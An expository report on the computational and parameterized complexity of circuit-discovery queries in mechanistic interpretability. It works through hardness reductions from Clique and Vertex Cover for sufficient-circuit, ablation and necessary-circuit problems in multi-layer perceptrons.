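# When circuit discovery becomes tractable: the parameterized complexity of interpretability queries

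## Circuit queries and the meaning of fixed-parameter tractability

Mechanistic interpretability research explains the behaviour of a trained neural network by examining its internal parts. Much of it rests on the hypothesis that a small part of the network carries out a particular task. Researchers call this part a circuit, which is a subset of the network's neurons (or of larger components) and the connections among them, and they call the search for it circuit discovery. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) observes that most circuit discovery algorithms are heuristics without rigorous guarantees.

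Circuit discovery has a large search space, since a network of 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ subsets of neurons, or about 10⁹⁰. Large search spaces can sometimes be searched quickly. A road map also contains an enormous number of routes between two towns, yet a navigation program finds the shortest in moments. Whether circuit discovery allows a similar shortcut depends on exactly what one asks for. Complexity theorists therefore work with circuit queries, which are precisely stated problems of finding a circuit with a given property or deciding whether one exists. Most of the queries they have analysed are hard in the worst case. Parameterized complexity is a finer branch of the theory used to find the source of the hardness. If the running time grows explosively only with some quantity that stays small in practice, such as the number of layers, the query may still be manageable.

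The question began in neuroscience. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, asked how many experiments a scientist would need to find which neurons cause a given behaviour in an animal, if each experiment consists of silencing or stimulating chosen neurons and seeing whether the behaviour survives. The paper showed that six questions of this kind need exponentially many experiments in general, unless P = NP (roughly, unless every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable). Some of these questions concern sets of neurons that suffice for the behaviour with all others silent, and some concern sets whose silencing abolishes it. For artificial networks, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, analysed explanations in terms of input features. Bernardo Subercaseaux,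 a co-author, named queries about internal circuits as an open problem in a 2020 thesis with the same title. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, then proved that two basic circuit queries are hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), they credited Subercaseaux with identifying the problem and extended the analysis to a wide range of other queries.

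### The network and its circuits

The theorems concern the multi-layer perceptron, a plain kind of network that also forms a component of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Its neurons stand in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the preceding layer by weights, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Write hᵢ for the outputs of layer i, Wᵢ for the weights leading into that layer and bᵢ for its biases. Starting from the input, h₀ = x, the rule is

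hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ).

In every layer but the last, fᵢ is the ReLU function max(0, z). The last layer applies a step function with threshold zero, so each output is 0 or 1. M(x) is the output of network M on input x, and |M| is the number of neurons in M. In the proofs, the input neurons count as a layer, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 3.

Adolfi and colleagues give two versions of the step function, which equals 1 at zero in the first and 0 at zero in the second. They do not comment on the difference, but it is harmless because, when the inputs, weights and biases are whole numbers, lowering the output neuron's bias by one converts the first version into the second.

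A circuit C of M is a subset of M's neurons with all the connections M has among them, and its size |C| is the number of neurons in it. To run C alone, one deletes every other neuron. This is called zero-ablation because it is equivalent to fixing the deleted neurons' outputs at zero, while the remaining neurons keep their weights and biases. The input and output neurons always stay so that the circuit can be compared with the network. Critics object that zero is arbitrary, because a neuron in the intact network may never output zero. Some queries therefore use patching, which replaces a neuron's output with the value it takes on a different input.

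For example, a network with two input neurons, two hidden neurons and one output neuron can compute OR on inputs of 0s and 1s. Each hidden neuron copies a different input, and the output neuron adds the two copies with a bias of −½, so the network outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1. If the second hidden neuron is deleted, the output neuron still outputs 1 on the input (1, 1), because it receives 1 − ½ = ½. On the input (0, 1), the four remaining neurons output 0, while the whole network outputs 1.

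### Local and global queries

A circuit is sufficient if, run alone, it gives the same output as the whole network. This definition must specify a domain of inputs, because the four-neuron circuit in the example is sufficient on (1, 1) but not on every input. A local query requires the property to hold on given inputs, often a single one, and a global query requires it to hold on every possible input. The local form of the central problem is as follows.

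> Bounded Local Sufficient Circuit
>
> Given: a multi-layer perceptron M, an input x, and a whole number u no greater than |M|.
>
> Find: a circuit C of M with at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), or report that there is none.

In the global form, x is not given, and C(x) = M(x) must hold for every x. The proofs take x to range over all vectors of 0s and 1s. Without the requested size u, the problem would be trivial, because the whole network is a sufficient circuit of itself. In the OR network, the local query for (1, 1) has a solution at u = 4 but not at u = 3, and the global query has none below u = 5.

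A sufficient circuit is minimal if no neurons can be removed without making it insufficient, and minimum if no sufficient circuit in the network is smaller. A minimal circuit may be far larger than a minimum one. The hardness proofs are mostly for the yes/no version of a query, where the task is only to decide whether a suitable circuit exists. Any method that finds such a circuit also answers the yes/no question, so if the yes/no version is hard, finding a circuit is hard too.

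### Polynomial time and NP

Complexity theory measures an algorithm by how quickly its number of steps grows with n, the length of the input. For a circuit query, the input is a description of the whole network, including every weight and bias. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than n^c for some constant c. NP contains the yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The local sufficient circuit problem is in NP because a proposed circuit can be checked by counting its neurons and running it once on x.

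A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be reduced to it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP, which very few theorists expect. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete.

Some circuit queries also involve three neighbouring classes. A problem is in coNP if its "no" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly. For example, a single set of five deletions that changes a network's output refutes the claim that no five deletions can change it. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if answers to NP questions were available in a single step. Global queries tend to fall in this class because checking that a proposed circuit agrees with the network on all inputs is itself hard. The class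 #P contains problems that ask for the number of solutions.

All of these statements concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness means that no algorithm is fast on every network, but the networks that training produces could still be easier. Adolfi and colleagues argue for starting with the worst case because too little is known about the structure of trained networks to justify a more favourable assumption.

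### Vertex Cover and Clique

Parameterized complexity studies how the running time depends on a measured quantity of each instance, the parameter k, separately from the input size n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if some algorithm solves it in f(k)·n^c steps, where f is any computable function, however fast it grows, and the exponent c does not depend on k.

Barceló and colleagues introduce the idea with two NP-complete problems about graphs. A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. Vertex Cover is the problem of deciding whether some k vertices together touch every edge. Clique is the problem of deciding whether some k vertices are all joined to each other.

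A simple branching method solves Vertex Cover. It picks an edge that no chosen vertex touches. One of the edge's two endpoints must be in the cover, so the method tries each in turn. Each choice uses one of the k allowed vertices, so the branching stops after at most k rounds, with at most 2^k branches. The total work is about 2^k times the size of the graph. For k = 10 and 10,000 vertices, a graph that ten vertices can cover has fewer than 100,000 edges (the algorithm can immediately reject any graph with more), so the graph has at most about 110,000 vertices and edges in total. Multiplying by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 gives about 110 million steps, which take a fraction of a second on a machine that performs a billion steps per second.

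Nobody has found such a method for Clique. Two vertices with no edge between them cannot both belong to the clique, but knowing this still leaves thousands of other candidates. The obvious algorithm tries every set of k vertices. For the same numbers there are about 2.7 × 10³³ sets of ten, and the same machine, checking one set per step, would need nearly 10¹⁷ years. Doubling the number of vertices roughly doubles the work for Vertex Cover but multiplies the work for Clique by about a thousand. Algorithms based on fast matrix multiplication lower the exponent for Clique from k to roughly 0.8k, but the exponent still grows in proportion to k.

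Fixed-parameter tractability helps only when the parameter is small. At k = 100, the factor 2^k is about 10³⁰, which makes the Vertex Cover method above as impractical as exhaustive search for Clique at k = 10.

### The classes beyond FPT

Clique is in XP, the class of problems solvable in n^f(k) steps, because an algorithm can try all sets of k vertices. This running time is polynomial for each fixed k, but the exponent may grow with k. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on form a hierarchy between FPT and XP. They are defined using logic circuits, which are built from AND, OR and NOT gates and are unrelated to the neural circuits discussed in this report. The defining question is whether setting exactly k inputs of a logic circuit to 1 can make its output 1. A gate is called large if it has more than two inputs. A parameterized problem belongs to W[t] if it translates into this question for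 logic circuits of some constant depth in which no path from input to output passes through more than t large gates.

A circuit with one large gate can check for a clique. It has an input for each vertex and a small gate for each missing edge that outputs 1 unless both endpoints are on, and all of these small gates feed into a single large AND. Dominating Set, which asks for k vertices such that every other vertex is a neighbour of at least one of them, seems to need two large gates in sequence, with a large OR over the neighbourhood of each vertex feeding into a large AND over all the vertices. Clique is complete for W[1], and Dominating Set is complete for W[2].

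Parameterized complexity translates one problem into another using fpt-reductions. An fpt-reduction may take f(k)·n^c steps, and the new parameter must be bounded by a function of the old one, regardless of the graph's size. If Clique has an fpt-reduction to a problem, that problem is W[1]-hard, so it is not fixed-parameter tractable unless FPT = W[1]. Theorists consider this equality about as unlikely as P = NP.

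Some problems are worse still. Colouring the vertices of a graph with k colours so that neighbours always differ is NP-hard at k = 3, so keeping the number of colours small brings no relief. Such a problem is para-NP-hard: it remains NP-hard with the parameter fixed at some constant. It cannot lie in XP unless P = NP, because an XP algorithm would run in polynomial time at k = 3. The class para-NP itself contains the problems whose proposed solutions one can check in f(k)·n^c steps. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, set out the order of the classes:

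P ⊆ FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ XP ∩ para-NP.

Theorists believe every inclusion in this chain is strict. In practice, the classes differ in how much a small parameter helps with a hard circuit query. An FPT algorithm confines the combinatorial explosion to the parameter, while an XP algorithm runs in polynomial time for each fixed parameter value, but with an exponent that grows with that value. A para-NP-hard query remains NP-hard even when the parameter is a small constant.

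### The exponential time hypothesis

W[1]-hardness implies that the exponent of n must depend on k, but does not determine how strongly. An algorithm for Clique that took n^√k steps would be consistent with everything so far, and it would be useful. For k = 10 and 10,000 vertices, it would need about 4.5 × 10¹² steps, or 75 minutes on the machine above.

Theorists exclude it by assuming the exponential time hypothesis of Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, a stronger conjecture than FPT ≠ W[1]. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for v variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each on at most three variables. Trying all assignments takes about 2^v steps. Under the hypothesis, there is a constant δ > 0 such that no algorithm solves every instance in 2^(δv) steps, so better algorithms may lower the base of the exponential but still take exponential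 time.

One consequence is that no algorithm solves Clique in f(k)·n^o(k) steps, where o(k) is any exponent that grows more slowly than k. The proof reduces three-colouring to Clique. Under the hypothesis, three-colouring also takes exponential time in the number m of vertices. The reduction divides the m vertices into k groups and builds a new graph with one vertex for each valid colouring of each group, at most 3^(m/k) per group. Two of the new vertices are joined if they come from different groups and their colourings are compatible. A clique of size k then contains one colouring per group, and together these colour the whole original graph. The new graph has at most N = k·3^(m/k) vertices. If k grows slowly enough alongside m, an algorithm that found the clique in f(k)·N^o(k) steps would find the colouring in 2^o(m) steps, contradicting the hypothesis.

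Reductions carry this bound over to other problems, but the bound weakens as the reduction enlarges the parameter. If a reduction turns a clique of size k into a circuit of size about k², the bound for the circuit problem rules out only exponents that grow more slowly than the square root of the circuit size. The hypothesis also matters for Ramaswamy's claim, from neuroscience, that no general method can succeed with a sub-exponential number of experiments unless P = NP. A reduction from an NP-complete problem, assuming only P ≠ NP, rules out only polynomial numbers of experiments. Ruling out all sub-exponential numbers requires an assumption as strong as the exponential time hypothesis.

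### Which quantities serve as parameters

Adolfi and colleagues measure the same seven quantities on the given network and the requested circuit. The values for the OR network and its four-neuron circuit illustrate these quantities.

| Parameter | Given network | Requested circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (number of layers) | 3 | 3 |
| Width (neurons in the largest layer) | 2 | 2 |
| Total neurons | 5 | 4 |
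| Input neurons | 2 | 2 |
| Output neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Largest weight | 1 | 1 |
| Largest bias, ignoring sign | ½ | ½ |

The total number of neurons in the requested circuit is the requested size u. Some queries add other parameters, such as the size of H, a candidate set of neurons chosen in advance to which the query is restricted. The parameters are not independent, since the total number of neurons in a network is at most its depth times its width.

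Fourteen parameters form 16,383 non-empty sets, and for each set one can ask whether a query becomes tractable when every parameter in the set is small. Two rules, which Adolfi and colleagues take from earlier work by Wareham, make most of the separate proofs unnecessary. If a query is fixed-parameter tractable relative to a set of parameters, it is also fixed-parameter tractable relative to any larger set containing it, because the algorithm can ignore the additional parameters. It follows that if a query is not fixed-parameter tractable relative to a set, it is not fixed-parameter tractable relative to any smaller set inside it. Ordyniak and colleagues use the same principle to condense hundreds of results on explanation problems into a few tables.

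Adolfi and colleagues prove that the bounded local sufficient circuit problem is fixed-parameter tractable relative to the total number of neurons in the given network, and also relative to the network's depth and width together. They prove that it is W[1]-hard relative to a set of twelve parameters, all fourteen except the given network's width and total neurons. Their paper does not list what these results imply for each combination of depth, width and total neurons, but the implications can be derived directly from the two rules.

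| Parameters kept small | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total neurons | FPT | Proved directly |
| Depth and total neurons | FPT | Contains total neurons |
| Width and total neurons | FPT | Contains total neurons |
| Depth, width and total neurons | FPT | Contains total neurons |
| Depth and width | FPT | Proved directly |
| Depth | Not FPT unless FPT = W[1] | Belongs to the hard set of twelve |
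| Width | Not settled by these theorems | Neither rule applies |

Neither rule determines whether the problem is tractable when width is the only parameter. Width belongs to a tractable pair, but tractability does not pass down to smaller sets, and width is not in the hard set. The proof supports the 2025 list of parameters, which includes the depth of the given network. It builds a four-layer network with one neuron for every vertex and every edge of a graph, so the depth is constant and the width grows with the graph. The list that Adolfi and colleagues printed in 2024 has width in place of depth, which would seem to settle the question, but that list does not match the construction.

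The same reasoning extends to all fourteen parameters, although the paper does not draw this conclusion either. The 4,095 combinations drawn from the hard set of twelve are all hard. Another 8,192 are tractable because they contain the total number of neurons in the given network, and 2,048 more because they contain both its depth and its width. Three theorems thus decide 14,335 of the 16,383 combinations. Adolfi and colleagues prove three matching theorems for the global problem, so the count is the same there. The remaining 2,048 combinations all include the given network's width but neither its depth nor its total number of neurons.

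## Hardness proofs for small sufficient circuits

A single construction proves hardness for the set of twelve parameters. Given a graph and a number k, Adolfi and colleagues build a network that has a sufficient circuit of a certain size if and only if the graph has a clique of k vertices. A fast method for finding small sufficient circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly.

### From a graph to a network

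The network has four layers. In the table below, m stands for k(k−1)/2, the number of edges in a clique of k vertices.

| Layer | Neurons | Receives, with weight 1 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One | The input x | 0 |
| Vertex | One for each vertex of the graph | The input neuron | 0 |
| Edge | One for each edge of the graph | The neurons of its two endpoints | −1 |
| Output | One | Every edge neuron | −(m − 1) |

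All other weights are 0. The query fixes the input at x = 1 and sets the requested size to m + k + 2.

On this input every vertex neuron outputs 1. An edge neuron works as an AND gate. It outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if the circuit keeps both of its endpoints and 1 − 1 = 0 if one is missing. If both are missing, ReLU turns −1 into 0. The output neuron counts the active edge neurons and subtracts m − 1, so its sum is above zero exactly when at least m edge neurons are active.

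The paper defines the step function in two ways, and the proof requires the version that equals 0 at zero. Under the other version, m − 1 active edges would be enough, so a clique with one edge missing would be counted as complete.

The proof also does not handle two special cases. A graph with fewer than m edges cannot contain the clique, but its network outputs 0, and so does a circuit made of only the input and output neurons, so the answer to the query would wrongly be "yes". When k = 2, the appendix's limit of m on the circuit's width allows only one of the two vertex neurons. The result still holds, because a program can count the edges, and solve k = 1 and k = 2 directly, before it builds a network.

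### A triangle with one extra edge

In this example, the graph has vertices a, b, c and d and edges ab, ac, bc and cd, and k = 3. The network has 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 neurons. Since m = 3, the output bias is −2 and the requested size is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. A circuit of that size leaves out two of the eight hidden neurons. The table compares the whole network with two such circuits.

| Neuron | Whole network | Circuit without d and cd | Circuit without a and ac |
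|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 1 | – |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 1 | – | 1 |
| ab | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ac | 1 | 1 | – |
| bc | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cd | 1 | – | 1 |
| Sum at the output | 4 − 2 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first circuit contains the triangle and is sufficient. The second has the same number of neurons, but the edge neuron ab receives a signal only from b and stays inactive, so only two edges are active, one too few. This circuit would be sufficient under the other version of the step function. There are 28 ways to leave out two hidden neurons, and only removing d and cd preserves the output.

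### Why only a clique fits the requested size

One direction of the general proof assumes that the graph has a clique of k vertices. The circuit keeps the neurons for those k vertices and for the m edges between them, along with the input and output neurons. The output sum is m − (m − 1) = 1, so the circuit outputs 1, as the whole network does.

For the other direction, suppose that some circuit of at most m + k + 2 neurons outputs 1. It must contain at least m active edge neurons as well as the input and output neurons, so it has at most k vertex neurons. Every active edge has both endpoints among these vertices, and k vertices have at most m edges between them. The circuit can therefore contain m active edge neurons only if it keeps exactly k vertex neurons and the graph joins every pair of the corresponding vertices, so these vertices form a clique.

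The same network proves the global query hard. With a single input neuron there are only two inputs of 0s and 1s, and on x = 0 the network and all of its circuits output 0. A circuit that is sufficient on x = 1 is therefore sufficient on both.

### Which quantities the construction keeps small

| Parameter | Given network | Requested circuit | Requested circuit at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 4 | 4 | 4 |
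| Width | Number of vertices or edges, whichever is larger | m | 45 |
| Total neurons | Vertices + edges + 2 | m + k + 2 | 57 |
| Input neurons | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output neurons | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest bias, ignoring sign | m − 1 | m − 1 | 44 |

All the quantities except the width and total size of the given network are constants or depend only on k. If an algorithm were fixed-parameter tractable in those twelve quantities together, running it on these networks would decide Clique in f(k)·n^c steps, so FPT would equal W[1].

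The query therefore remains hard even when the model is shallow and the circuit is small. A graph with a million edges gives a four-layer network of more than a million neurons, in which the circuit for k = 10 has 57 neurons. The difficulty is in choosing those 57 from more than a million. On the input x = 1, all the hidden neurons have the same activation. When the graph has many more than m edges and no vertex touches too many of them, deleting any single neuron leaves the output at 1. In such a graph, neither activations nor single ablations show which neurons belong to the clique.

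For some parameters, the construction proves a stronger result than the W[1]-hardness that Adolfi and colleagues state. The given network's depth, number of input neurons, number of output neurons and largest weight are constants that do not depend on k. Since Clique is NP-hard, the circuit query is NP-hard even on networks with four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and no weight above 1. The query is therefore para-NP-hard when parameterized by these four quantities.

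The construction needs two hidden layers, which the paper also does not discuss. With one hidden layer and one output neuron, the local query is easy. Each hidden neuron receives signals only from the input neurons, which always stay, so its contribution to the output sum does not depend on which other neurons the circuit keeps. An algorithm can sort the hidden neurons by contribution and keep the most helpful ones until the output is right. In the clique network, by contrast, the vertex neuron a contributes nothing unless the circuit also keeps a neighbour of a and the edge neuron between them, so no simple ranking can capture the value of each neuron.

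The proof uses artificial networks whose weights are all 0 or 1. Nobody would train a network to count edges this way, so finding small sufficient circuits may still be easier in trained networks.

### Enumeration and the exponent of the requested size

A small requested size s makes the local query somewhat easier. An algorithm can list every set of at most s neurons and run each on the input x. A network of N neurons has at most about N^s such sets, and each run takes polynomial time, so the local query is in XP relative to s. The table gives the number of runs for a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, excluding sets smaller than s, which add at most about 0.1%.

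| Hidden neurons in the circuit | Circuits to run | Time at a billion runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10⁷ | 0.05 seconds |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ | 26 years |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10³³ | 9 × 10¹⁶ years |

The exponential time hypothesis limits how far a better method could lower this exponent. Adolfi and colleagues do not derive this limit, but it follows from their reduction and the result that, under the hypothesis, no algorithm solves Clique in f(k)·n^o(k) steps. *Almost Optimal Time Lower Bound for Approximating Parameterized Clique, CSP, and More* (2024) cites that result.

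The derivation starts from the requested size,

s = k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 = k(k+1)/2 + 2,

so k is roughly √(2s). The network's description is only polynomially longer than the graph's. A graph with v vertices has fewer than v² edges, so the weights between the vertex and edge layers number fewer than v³. Now suppose that an algorithm solved the circuit query in f(s)·n^o(√s) steps, where n is the length of the network's description. Since √s grows in proportion to k, and n is at most a fixed power of v, the algorithm would decide Clique in g(k)·v^o(k) steps for some function g. The hypothesis forbids this. **Under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm solves the local sufficient circuit query in f(s)·n^o(√s) steps.**

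This leaves a wide gap between the exponent of about s that enumeration needs and the √s that the bound guarantees. The gap arises because edge neurons make up most of the requested circuit. *Can You Link Up With Treewidth?* (2024) describes the same loss in other reductions from Clique and explains how to avoid it by starting from a pattern with k vertices and only about k edges. The standard tool is a theorem of Dániel Marx about finding such a pattern in a graph whose vertices have k colours. The task is to pick one vertex of each colour so that the chosen vertices have an edge wherever the pattern has one. The theorem shows that, for suitable sparse patterns, the hypothesis excludes exponents that grow more slowly than k/log k.

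This theorem applies after a small change to the clique network that Adolfi and colleagues do not consider. The new network keeps only the edges whose colours match an edge of the pattern. It replaces the single output neuron with p output neurons, one for each edge of the pattern. Each has bias 0 and is connected to the edge neurons with the matching colours. If some edge of the pattern has no match in the graph, the answer is "no". On x = 1 every output is 1. A sufficient circuit needs at least one active edge neuron for each output and, provided that every vertex of the pattern has an edge, at least one vertex neuron of each colour. A requested size of 1 + k + 2p allows exactly one of each, so the chosen vertices must form the pattern. When p is proportional to k, so is s. If the hypothesis is true, this rules out exponents that grow more slowly than s/log s, so enumeration is close to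 the best possible general method.

The hypothesis is now in doubt. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a preprint reporting a deterministic subexponential-time algorithm for 3-SAT, and Anthropic independently reported such an algorithm later that month. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out that either algorithm refutes the hypothesis if its reported running time holds. Both bounds on the exponent would then lose their support. NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness would be unaffected, because they rest on P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1], and no known argument turns a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT into a fixed-parameter algorithm for Clique. The same paper recovers some older running-time bounds from FPT ≠ W[1] alone and proves seven more for problems about graphs and set systems. For the circuit query, the reduction of Adolfi and colleagues shows only that the exponent cannot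 stay constant as s grows, under that assumption.

### Circuits close to the smallest size

A researcher may not need the smallest circuit if a slightly larger one is easy to find, and the clique network does not rule this out. Greedy deletion goes through the neurons one by one and removes each one it can without changing the output. In the clique network, it always stops with exactly m edge neurons and their endpoints. Those edges have at most 2m endpoints, so the circuit has at most 3m + 2 neurons. Every sufficient circuit has at least m + k + 2, so greedy deletion comes within a factor of three of the minimum. At k = 10, it leaves at most 137 neurons, while the minimum is 57 if the graph has the clique.

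Adolfi and colleagues use a second network, built from Vertex Cover, to rule out closer approximations. They conclude that, unless P = NP, the smallest sufficient circuit has no polynomial-time approximation scheme, meaning a family of polynomial-time algorithms that come within any chosen percentage of the minimum. The network has five layers: the input neuron, a NOT neuron for each vertex, an AND neuron for each edge, a NOT neuron for each edge, and an output neuron that computes AND. The intended circuit keeps all the edge neurons, and the vertex neurons it keeps form a vertex cover. On graphs where no vertex has more than a fixed number of edges, the cover makes up a substantial share of the circuit. A close approximation of the smallest circuit would therefore give a close approximation of the smallest cover, and finding one is known to be hard.

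The argument relies on every neuron in a circuit having an incoming connection from another neuron in the circuit, but the appendix's definition of a circuit does not require this. A NOT neuron without incoming signals outputs its bias, which is 1. The input neuron, the output neuron and the edge NOT neurons alone therefore reproduce the output, whether or not the graph has a small vertex cover. The result holds if the definition requires these incoming connections, which would fit the main text's informal description of sufficient circuits as sets of neurons "connected end-to-end". The clique reduction avoids this problem because none of its hidden neurons has a positive bias.

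### Counting sufficient circuits

Hard search problems can be easy in practice when solutions are plentiful, because a heuristic may find one by luck. Adolfi and colleagues ask whether a researcher could measure how common sufficient circuits are in a given network. Counting them is at least as hard as counting cliques of k vertices, because the clique network has exactly one sufficient circuit of the requested size for each such clique, and none smaller. The example graph has one triangle, so its network has one sufficient circuit of at most eight neurons.

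Counting sufficient circuits of bounded size is thus at least as hard as counting cliques. The local version is #P-complete. By a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, a polynomial-time algorithm for such counting problems would yield one for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which includes NP and Σ₂ᵖ. Keeping the hard set of twelve parameters small does not help, because counting is #W[1]-hard relative to them, the counterpart of W[1]-hardness for counting problems. The paper's main text describes the global counts as #P-complete too, but the appendix proves only that they are #P-hard. Membership in #P would require a fast check of each proposed circuit, and checking agreement on all inputs is not fast.

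These theorems concern exact counts, but an estimate is enough for some purposes. Since a computer can check local sufficiency with one run, it can test randomly chosen circuits and record the share that are sufficient. Ten thousand tests usually give that share to within one percentage point. In the example, 7 of the 256 subsets of hidden neurons yield a sufficient circuit, and sampling would soon reveal this. Sampling fails when sufficient circuits are rare, which is when the question matters most. With ten thousand tests, a share of one in a billion would almost always look like zero. Unless P = NP, no other fast method can reliably estimate the number of bounded-size sufficient circuits even to within a factor of two, because such an estimate would show whether the number is zero and so answer the original NP-hard query.

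In very small networks, researchers can test every circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They listed all of its circuits and ran each on its own, and 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. There can be more circuits than the 64 subsets of six hidden neurons because each circuit selects connections as well as neurons. For networks with two hidden layers of two to five neurons, the full list was too long, so they tested only circuits that omitted more than 30 per cent of the components.

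They also trained a network with 784 input neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate the whole network's circuits, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last four layers, which have three, three, three and one neurons. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

These trained networks have many sufficient circuits, whereas the triangle example has a single small one. Having many makes it easier to find some sufficient circuit, but not the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues note that it also complicates interpretation, because each circuit is a potential rival explanation of the same behaviour.

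### Minimal circuits of any size

Adolfi and colleagues leave open the complexity of finding a minimal sufficient circuit of unbounded size, in both the local and global forms, with or without parameters. For minimal circuits of bounded size, they show that the local query is NP-complete and the global query is NP-hard. They do not determine how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the optimum for either bounded query. They also leave open the global query for quasi-minimal circuits, in which only one neuron needs to be indispensable.

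The clique reduction proves hardness only because the query limits the circuit's size. In the example, greedy deletion might begin by removing the edge neuron ab. Three edges stay active and the output remains 1, but any further deletion changes it. The resulting circuit is minimal but has nine neurons, one more than the smallest sufficient circuit. Greedy deletion therefore makes it easy to find a minimal circuit in a clique network, so the reduction cannot show that the unbounded query is hard.

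Greedy deletion succeeds there because sufficiency in the clique network is monotonic: adding neurons to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that, under this condition, one pass of greedy deletion ends in a minimal circuit. Without monotonicity, the method can stop too early. In the paper's example, a system combines the outputs of several components by XOR, and its overall output equals its second input, x₂. One circuit consists of a component that outputs x₂ and two components that both output x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit is correct. Removing any one component makes it wrong, so a method that tests only single deletions stops there. However, removing both x₁ components together leaves a correct circuit with a single component.

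The same difficulty affects Adolfi and colleagues' claim that counting minimal circuits of unbounded size is #P-complete in the local case. To show membership in #P, they assume a fast way to verify that a proposed circuit is minimal. But testing single deletions is not enough when sufficiency is not monotonic, and the number of larger sets to test grows exponentially. Their #P-hardness proof uses the Vertex Cover network, so it needs the same extra condition on incoming connections as the approximation result. Without that condition, the network has exactly one minimal sufficient circuit, however many minimal vertex covers the graph has.

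## Hardness proofs for ablation, clamping and necessary circuits

A sufficient circuit can produce an output on its own, but the output may not depend on its neurons, because another sufficient circuit may produce the same output when the first one fails. Researchers usually study dependence by intervening on a component. If performance drops, they conclude that the component is necessary (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). Adolfi and colleagues define three queries that extend this idea from single components to sets of neurons.

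The ablation query takes a network M, an input x and a limit k. A solution is a set of at most k neurons whose deletion changes M's output on x. The deletion must leave all output neurons and at least one input neuron in place. An analyst could use such a set to switch off an unwanted behaviour with a small edit.

In the clamping query, the analyst fixes chosen neurons at a given value r instead of deleting them, for example to keep a few neurons permanently active. The analyst can clamp any neurons except the output neurons. Ablation is essentially clamping with r = 0. Because r is fixed, the query does not cover noise ablation, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) defines as drawing the replacement value from a chosen noise distribution.

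A necessary circuit is a set of neurons that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit. Deleting it disables all sufficient circuits, however much redundancy the network has. Necessary circuits are useful when discovery methods give unstable results. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit found. If all the circuits found are sufficient, a necessary circuit contains at least one neuron from each.

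Every necessary circuit also solves the ablation query. A necessary circuit shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so the neurons left after deleting it cannot form a sufficient circuit, and the output must change. A solution to the ablation query need not be a necessary circuit, because deleting more neurons may restore the original output.

The hardness results concern the search for a small set. Testing whether a given set solves the ablation query takes a single run. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) applies a similar test to a circuit of attention heads (components that move information between words) in the language model GPT-2 Medium, and counts the circuit as necessary if performance falls when the heads are ablated and the rest of the model is left intact. Such a drop shows that the model depends on those heads in its current configuration. It does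 not show that the heads overlap with every sufficient circuit, or that no smaller set would have the same effect.

### The regulator network for ablation

In the clique network for sufficient circuits, deletions can only weaken the signal at the output. In the reduction from Clique to ablation, by contrast, the right k deletions switch the output on. Adolfi and colleagues achieve this with regulator neurons, which stay inactive until the analyst deletes the neurons that suppress them. As before, m = k(k−1)/2.

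| Layer | Neurons | Receives | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One | The input x, with weight 0 | 1 |
| Pair | A suppressor and a supporter for each vertex | The input neuron, with weight 1 | 0 |
| Regulator | One for each vertex | Its suppressor, with weight −2, and its supporter, with weight 1 | 0 |
| Edge | One for each edge | The regulators of its two endpoints, with weight 1 | −1 |
| Output | One | Every edge neuron, with weight 1 | −(m − 1) |

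In the intact network, every regulator receives 1 − 2 = −1 and outputs 0, so all the edge neurons are inactive and the network outputs 0. Deleting a vertex's suppressor leaves the vertex's regulator with only the supporter's signal, so the regulator outputs 1. An edge neuron is active when the regulators of both its endpoints are active, and the network outputs 1 once m edge neurons are active. If the graph has a clique of k vertices, deleting their k suppressors therefore changes the output.

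Deleting any other hidden neuron only removes a signal that could help raise the output, so k deletions can activate at most k regulators. As in the earlier clique network, these regulators activate m edge neurons only if their vertices form a clique.

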